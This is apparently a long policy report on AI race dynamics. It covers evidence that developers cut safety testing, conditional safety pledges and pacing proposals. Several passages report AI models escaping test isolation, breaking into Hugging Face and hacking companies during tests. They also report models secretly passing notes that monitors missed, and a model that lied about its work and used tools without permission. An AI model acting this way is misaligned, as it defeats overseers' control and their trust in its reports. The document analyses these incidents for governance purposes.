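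Another advantage of the tabletop game is that players aren't limited to a list of actions. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, players could respond to an unsafe rival only by copying it or falling behind. They couldn't propose a treaty, complain to a regulator or sabotage the rival's work. Copying may have been common partly because players had so few options. When several teams in a more open game decide to attack the leader, their choice shows that informed people can find an attack reasonable in that position. This is useful for crisis planning, although it doesn't show how likely an attack is.

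*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of models in simulated nuclear crises, points out that language models can play thousands of games across many scenarios, which would be far too expensive with people. It adds that this is valuable only if researchers first establish where the models reason as people do and where they don't. The race experiment is one such check, and most of the models failed it. A thousand races with Claude Opus 5 would be more like watching one or two executives repeatedly than watching a thousand different ones.

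The model experiments would be more directly relevant if executives and officials asked AI systems for strategic advice. *AI Arms and Influence* found systematic differences between models and warns that the choice of system could affect how a crisis develops. Similarly, two companies in the same position might get opposite advice about safety if one asked GPT-5-nano and the other asked a Gemini model. But a short change to the prompt might reverse the advice, so results from a basic game don't reliably predict what either company would be told.

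These games do not all provide independent support for the theory of AI races. The laboratory game comes from Han's model, and the language models played that same game. The designers of Intelligence Rising set out to teach people about the dangers of a race. Results that the theory did not predict, such as people's weak response to a risk of 90%, therefore deserve the most attention.

Of the findings about people, their tendency to copy rivals is the most likely to apply outside the laboratory, because it also appears in many other experiments. Copying can spread caution as well as recklessness. In the race game, though, both players saw each other's choices, position and accumulated risk after every round. Alder sees when Birch launches a model, but not how many tests Birch ran first. Alder's executives can therefore copy only what they believe Birch did, and they may skip tests that Birch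 actually ran.

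## Which developers have cut safety work to keep up with rivals?

Outsiders cannot watch developers test their models, so the evidence consists mostly of leaks, the dates on published documents and companies' own admissions. This evidence often shows that a developer cut safety work, or that its staff felt pressure from rivals, but it seldom shows that the pressure caused the cut.

Five questions apply to each case:

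1. What had the company promised, or what did it usually do?
2. What did it cut?
3. What evidence links the cut to competition?
4. What did the company answer?
5. What harm followed?

This section grades separately whether a developer cut safety work and whether it did so to keep up with rivals. Each claim counts as *confirmed* if the company has admitted it or its own documents show it, *reported* if people with direct knowledge have described it, and *not shown* otherwise, however plausible.

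### Four cases from 2024 and 2025

| Developer and model | What changed | The cut | Competition as the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (May 2024) | Final safety tests took one week | Confirmed | Not shown |
| OpenAI, several models (early 2025) | Testing time fell from months to days | Time confirmed, quality reported | Reported |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Model card came three weeks after release | Confirmed | Not shown |
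| xAI, Grok 4 (July 2025) | Model card came six weeks after release | Confirmed | Not shown |

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the final tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a May launch date. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners, but a representative admitted that the schedule had been tight. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model for several months before its release.

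The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI moved the launch up to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The tests the Post described covered catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons, so even if the parents are right about the date, a longer schedule might not have revealed how the model would treat a suicidal teenager.

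Of the four cases, the one reported by the Financial Times has the best evidence of motive. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough as the company hurried to stay ahead. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, but some now had less than a week with a new model. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster.

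Google and xAI delayed publishing their test results, but that doesn't show that they skipped any tests. Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and considered the first release experimental. An adviser to xAI said that the company had checked Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Still, customers used both models for weeks before they could read the results.

### Models that run without their public safeguards

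*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a briefing in Washington on September 29, 2026, where Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside AI companies hadn't necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents but didn't name any.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted to running tests without their usual safeguards. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" them in the July test during which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models lacked the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

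It is less clear that either company took a shortcut. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their hacking abilities. This is a sensible reason, because if a model refuses to write an attack, its developer can't learn how good the attack would have been, and the test will understate the danger. However, a developer that switches off these refusals has to rely on other protections, mainly an isolated computer system and close monitoring. At OpenAI, the models escaped the isolated system, and the monitoring didn't flag what they were doing, although they had been passing notes to one another for months, as Gioino reports.

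Weak isolation or monitoring would be a shortcut if OpenAI had skimped on it to save time, but not if the company had never had those checks. In September, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment test, which examines whether a model behaves as intended, before wider internal use of its Astra model. It also began monitoring everything Astra does, including its written reasoning, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). These measures look more like an attempt to fill an old gap than to restore checks the company had dropped.

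The company's written promises don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI first placed a model at that level on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, so the promise didn't clearly cover the July test.

Competition might still explain the gap, because a company in a hurry may never build a protection that no customer asks for. Showing this would require evidence of a decision, such as managers rejecting a proposal for better monitoring because it would take too long. No such evidence is public. By the test above, the harm is confirmed, but a cut to safety work and a competitive motive are not.

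### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he argued their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. The companies' researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

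Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

This exchange is good evidence that fear of rivals affects how people at these companies justify their work. It fits either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But Coxon didn't accuse either company of cutting any particular test, report or safeguard, so his resignation can't confirm that either one cut safety work.

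David Robinson was better placed to know about specific cuts, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches during three and a half years at the company. In an October 3 essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He repeated to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was broken.

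OpenAI openly defends what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, watches for problems and then improves its protections. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That answers a charge of neglect, but a company can steadily improve its practices and still move too fast for them to keep up.

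Robinson's essay credibly describes a shortage of time, but it doesn't identify a test that OpenAI dropped because of a rival. A fixed launch schedule could also come from investors' demands or the company's own ambition.

People who resign in protest are an unrepresentative sample of employees, because those who believe their company is careful enough usually stay and say nothing in public. But some who stay evidently have doubts too, and they have salaries and shares to protect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, has since given talks to current employees and described their "conflicted feelings" to Mills.

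### Disclosure as a legal duty

Developers' obligations are easier to establish when the law requires them to be written down. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes developers disclose how they manage risks, as CIO Dive explains. Large developers must also follow what they publish and report on a new model by the time they release it. Since the law took effect in January 2026, a delay like Google's in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro might be illegal.

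In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "High". The Midas Project argued that the company's own framework required safeguards against deception and other misaligned behaviour for models with that rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

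OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Whether OpenAI cut required safety work is therefore disputed, and the disagreement over wording is not evidence of the company's motive.

OpenAI has since published a separate governance framework for its legal duties. The company says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. If it broke one of those additional promises, it might be cutting corners without breaking the law.

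### How outside experts rate the companies

The latest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to June 3. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where 4 is an A, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

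A low grade shows that the experts think a company does too little, not that it used to do more. Comparing grades with the December 2025 edition gives better evidence of change. In that edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already the top three with a C+ or a C, while xAI and DeepSeek had grades in the D range, according to Fortune (2025). The leaders' grades have barely changed since then, and two weaker companies have fallen to an F. However, a company's grade can fall even if it runs every test it ran before, because the experts choose their own weights and the grade also covers governance and research, among other things.

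The institute's report on xAI comes closest to describing missing safety work, though the experts didn't say why it was missing. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model. They also found large gaps in xAI's published evaluations, with no data on whether its models could do AI research.

The three failing companies are behind the American leaders, so one explanation is Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the weakest teams can take the biggest risks. But there are simpler explanations. A smaller company has less money for safety staff, and a weaker AI model may need fewer safeguards. The institute also reports that Mistral's leadership plays down the risk from frontier AI, so the company may see little reason to spend more on safety, whatever its rivals do.

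The index's experts ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, a year after the 2025 report that its testing had become less thorough. They cited its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Both accounts could be accurate if the company now runs more kinds of tests but spends less time on each.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some made their restraint depend on what rivals do. The index's clearest references to competitors concern these pledges.

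### When developers slowed down

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release because of safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

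The decision probably weakened OpenAI's competitive position. A month later, its older GPT-6 Astra was one point behind Anthropic's best model on the Artificial Analysis index, so the stronger version it withheld might have put OpenAI in front. OpenAI's choice not to release it is evidence that competition doesn't always override safety.

But customers would have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. As argued earlier, competition should put the least pressure on safety work that also makes a product reliable. A better test would be a developer that held back a model because it might harm other people, even though its customers would have liked it.

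The company also had other models to sell, so it had less to lose by cancelling one update than it would have had by cancelling its only product of the year. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and it expected those to be even more capable.

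A company that cancels a launch can still use the model itself. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants development to be safe internally too. But she added, "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Her wording suggests a lower bar for internal use, where this year's most serious known failures began.

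OpenAI's pause in August is stronger evidence of restraint because it slowed model development, not just one launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones and gathered evidence that its safeguards worked. It suspended research in which frontier models could run code or use the internet, and many projects involving Astra had to wait for tighter controls, according to TechSpot. In late September, OpenAI paused training again after another model escaped its test environment.

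OpenAI has said that these pauses set it back against rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. A company can make such statements just to improve its reputation, but OpenAI had suspended specific work, and it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development to test more safeguards, as IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports.

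However, both pauses came after models had already escaped, which fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems after they appear. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes slow down when it has just seen a failure, but weaker evidence that it would do so to prevent a danger nobody had yet seen. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, is one sign of a more preventive approach. It proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run of this kind.

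### Copyright and pirated books

Developers have also cited rivals as a reason for shortcuts outside safety testing. In April 2024, The New York Times reported on recordings of meetings at Meta, where managers discussed using copyrighted works without permission because negotiating licences would take too long. One executive said that only a lack of data kept Meta from matching ChatGPT. He said that OpenAI appeared to be using copyrighted material and that Meta could follow this "market precedent". Court filings later showed that Meta had downloaded books from LibGen, a library of pirated copies. Meta argued that training on them was fair use. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled for Meta against 13 authors but warned that others might win with better evidence. The motive is better documented here than in any of the safety cases because an executive was recorded describing it.

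### What leaks and missing baselines hide

OpenAI appears in most of the cases above, but that doesn't show it is the most careless developer. It releases many models, some of its staff talk to reporters, and it publishes long accounts of its own failures, so its lapses are easier to discover. A developer whose staff leak less can cut more tests and still be reported less often. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Alder, cuts tests on four releases and another, Birch, on eight. If Alder's staff leak half of its cuts and Birch's staff leak one in eight, reporters will hear about two cuts at Alder and one at Birch.

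Leaks also depend on what employees risk by talking. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders. Companies also have much more reason to announce a pause than a skipped test, so neither the known cases of restraint nor the known cuts to safety work are a representative sample.

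Even an accurate leak can be hard to interpret without a baseline. A company that used to spend 100 days on 20 tests, run one after another, might now spend five days. It may have dropped 19 of the tests, or it may have automated all 20 and run them at the same time. To tell which, an outsider would need to know which tests the company ran before and after the change, and how thoroughly.

People usually compare OpenAI's testing times with the six months that testers had with GPT-4. But more than competition has changed since then. Companies have automated many tests, they release models more often, and each new model may differ less from the one before. Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would test its models today if it had no close rivals.

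Outside assessors could help by recording which tests companies plan and which they drop. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would begin working inside the company. Records that start in late 2026 can't show what happened earlier, and Mills reports that critics worry about close ties between evaluators and the industry. Lehane acknowledges on OpenAI's behalf that, for now, frontier developers largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks. Public evidence can't establish which developer cuts the most safety work, or how much of it any developer would restore if its rivals slowed down.

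## Do safety promises survive when a rival moves ahead?

Several developers have written down what they would do if a rival got ahead or became careless. Most of these promises have come to depend more on what the rival does.

Suppose Alder has promised to finish its tests before every launch. If it launches early anyway, it breaks the promise. If the promise included an exception for when its rival Birch launches an untested model, and Birch does so, Alder can launch early without breaking its word. Alder could also rewrite the promise before the launch. The public faces the same half-tested model in all three cases, but critics can accuse Alder of breaking its promise only in the first.

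### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited this clause and a cap on its shareholders' returns as ways to align its incentives with a good outcome.

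A company that would help a careful rival to win has low enmity towards it, which makes the race safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But OpenAI decides for itself which rivals are careful enough, and the promise doesn't cover careless ones. The promise is also hard to apply to a close race. If Alder and Birch had both made it and each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, neither would clearly be ahead, so each could carry on until a leader emerged, which might not happen until one of them had built AGI.

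On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published five new principles that left out its charter's promise to help someone else finish first. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't say so, and the charter was still on the company's website in June. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Under the new text, OpenAI would cooperate for a time and then continue its own work.

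Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain why the old pledge was missing. A blog post he wrote earlier that month suggests a possible reason. According to Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". Someone who believes that would hesitate to help any single project finish first, however careful it was.

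### Exceptions for careless rivals

The charter deals with a rival that is ahead and careful. A year before the new principles, OpenAI added a rule for a rival that is careless. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to meet four conditions:

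1. It rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Critics singled out this exception at the time, as Fortune reported. Much depends on the third condition. In RAND's model of the race, one reckless country creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing, so under that model a second company could always claim to meet the condition. In reality, a second company can add to the danger. If Birch's model has a 10% chance of enabling a disaster and Alder's has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 14.5%. Someone has to decide whether the extra 4.5 percentage points are "meaningful". At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the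 safeguards, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed more. In 2023 the company promised to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In 2024 it added a footnote similar to OpenAI's later exception. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

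In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause unilaterally. The revised policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors continued. Anthropic did say it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic revised the promise openly rather than breaching it, but people who had relied on it lost the assurance it had given them.

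Google DeepMind moved in the same direction. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it said that if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other protective steps. In the February 2025 version, it said that such safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers provide them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This exception is looser than OpenAI's because it can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

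### For and against a conditional promise

If Alder would drop its promise as soon as Birch pulled ahead, putting that exception in writing is more honest. Regulators then know they can't rely on Alder's restraint in a close race. If Alder stopped alone, it might also leave the lead to the least careful company.

An exception can deter a rival from cutting corners, like the threat of retaliation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only if the response is quick. OpenAI's conditions would make its response slow and limited, so its exception is a weak deterrent. The threat is also unpleasant, because Alder would punish Birch by exposing the public to a second untested model.

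The main argument against these exceptions is that they let every company wait for another to delay first. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each promise to delay if they are leading and the danger is serious. Even if both know the danger is serious, neither has to delay if each believes the other has a stronger unreleased model.

### How matching promises unravel

Two companies with the same exception can also undo each other's promises by mistake. Suppose Alder and Birch both start with safeguards at 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. Either company may lower its safeguards if it believes the other's are weaker, but only to five points above the level it believes the other has. If Birch drops to 60 and Alder sees this correctly, Alder may drop to 65. Birch then has no excuse to go lower, so the decline stops. Without the five-point rule, Alder could respond to Birch's breach by dropping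 to any level, and Birch could follow.

But a wary company may underestimate its rival's safeguards. The table shows what happens if each company thinks the other's safeguards are ten points weaker than they are. The companies take turns reviewing their own safeguards, and neither wants to cheat.

| Review | Rival's real level | Level the company believes | Company's new level |
|---|---|---|---|
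| 1. Alder | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 2. Birch | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| 3. Alder | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| 4. Birch | 85 | 75 | 80 |

After ten reviews, the latest level would be 50, even though both companies had followed their own rules. If each had stayed at least ten points above its estimate of the other, the margin would have covered the error and the decline would never have begun.

If a promise lapses completely when one company thinks the other has broken it, a single false alarm can end it. Suppose each of two companies has a 5% chance every quarter of wrongly concluding that the other has broken the rules. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. If better checks reduced the 5% to 0.5%, the chance over three years would fall to 11%.

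OpenAI's conditions guard against some of this. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's conduct before reacting, and a public announcement would give the rival a chance to correct a mistake. However, none of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its original safeguards if the rival improves. Matching promises would last longer if they included this requirement and if outsiders could check what each company was doing.

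### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed checks of this kind as the first step towards a joint slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

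Amodei thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he believed, even an extra year or two of research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
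2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. This makes its promises easier to check but doesn't require it to slow down. Amodei left limits on speed to the later steps and noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

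Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that holds every company to the same pace helps the leader stay in front, so rivals have reason to suspect a leader's proposal even if it is sincere. But the leader also has more to lose than a laggard if others cheat.

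The White House accord of September 29 calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but it doesn't limit the speed of AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". On the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would spare OpenAI some pressure from investors, though Basu also reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

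In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped "to formalize" them over time. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise applies whatever rivals do, but Anthropic alone would judge whether its condition had been met.

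### Limits on how capable a model may be

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may surpass people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

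This sentence has no exception for rivals, so it is stronger than OpenAI's 2025 framework. But it doesn't specify which models would give up that control or who would decide, and the limits depend on an agreement.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure such limits. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and its perplexity measures how uncertain it remains about what comes next. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though he said they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz,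 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, an equivalent measure, and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details.

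Pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's internal capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Developers could also very easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to pursue the wrong aims. He proposed also tracking a finished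 model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues think the perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other proposals. One alternative, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is to limit how much computing power developers use to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. Audited figures would also make it harder for two companies to misjudge each other as Alder and Birch did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on the company's use of computing power, how much of its research is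 done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents.

For each proposal from a developer, the table shows what the company commits to do itself and what it leaves to an agreement or a law.

| Proposal | What the company does alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Admits embedded evaluators | Common standards and limits on speed |
| Amodei, November | Takes first voluntary steps, not yet formal rules | A law with speed limits |
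| Pachocki, November | Publishes OpenAI's perplexity figures | Limits that developers promise not to cross |
| Altman and Brockman, November | States that it would rather not build superintelligence than surrender human control | Limits on how far AI may surpass people |
| Kaplan, December | Publishes Anthropic's loss figures | Shared measures for setting the pace |

Most of the definite commitments in the middle column concern openness, and none sets a date, a speed or a level of capability at which the company must stop. Openness still has drawbacks, as Pachocki acknowledged, and companies need it before they can trust a limit. But a company could keep all these commitments and train its next model as fast as before.

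### The fear of losing to China

An agreement between American developers would not bind their Chinese rivals. Basu writes that Trump sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and on the day of the accord Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

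He believes that coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the American lead. How much time depends on the size of that lead. If the best Chinese open-weight model is 93 days behind, and American developers alone took a year longer to reach their next level, they would end up about nine months behind a rival that kept its pace. China might not keep its pace, because it has far less computing power and some of its developers may learn from American models. But a US official who fears the worst case will think a one-year slowdown helps China.

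Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States could slow down alone, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to them.

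Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either side builds AI.

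## Have AI developers or states attacked or obstructed one another?

The companies and governments that might one day slow AI development together have already obstructed one another for years, and they accuse one another of worse. The table lists the main cases, which range from obstruction to theft and physical damage.

| Case | Actor and target | Proof that it happened | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
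| Loss of access to Claude, 2025 | Anthropic, against Windsurf and OpenAI | Admitted | Competition, scarce capacity, alleged breach of terms |
| Chip export controls, since 2022 | United States, against China | Published rules | Disputed |
| Theft of Google's secrets, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, against Google | Conviction, under appeal | Profit |
| Theft of xAI's secrets, 2025 | OpenAI, allegedly, against xAI | Lawsuit dismissed | Alleged competition |
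| Distillation, since 2024 | Six Chinese developers, allegedly, against American ones | Accusations by companies and US agencies | Alleged savings of time and money |
| Disrupted training, 2024 | An intern, allegedly, against ByteDance colleagues | Employer's accusation | Reported grievance |
| Attack on a chatbot service, 2025 | Unknown, against DeepSeek | DeepSeek's statement | Unknown |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models, without orders | Admitted | Answers to a test |
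| Strikes on data centres, March 2026 | Iran, against Amazon's sites in the Gulf | Amazon's statement and Iranian media | War |

### Withdrawing a product

In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a start-up with a popular programming tool, less than a week's notice that it would lose most of its direct access to Claude. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for his company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for long-term customers. Windsurf's chief executive said the start-up had been willing to pay for full capacity.

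OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition then bought the company and announced that Windsurf's users would have full access to Claude again. Anthropic's shortage of computing power is very unlikely to have ended in those few weeks, so it probably cut access mainly because OpenAI was the prospective buyer.

WIRED reported in August that Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, and the company said OpenAI's engineers had been using its programming tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard in the industry, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's. The reply did not defend everyday programming, the use Anthropic had complained about. Anthropic said it would still allow access for comparisons and safety tests. Such access is worth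 keeping because it lets rivals check the safety of each other's models, as the two companies did in tests they published later that month.

Both decisions were obstruction, and Anthropic made them openly about its own product. They hurt Windsurf more than they hurt OpenAI, although Windsurf was only a customer affected by the rivalry between the two companies.

### Are export controls security policy or obstruction?

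The United States obstructs China's AI development on a much larger scale. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and it has changed the rules many times since.

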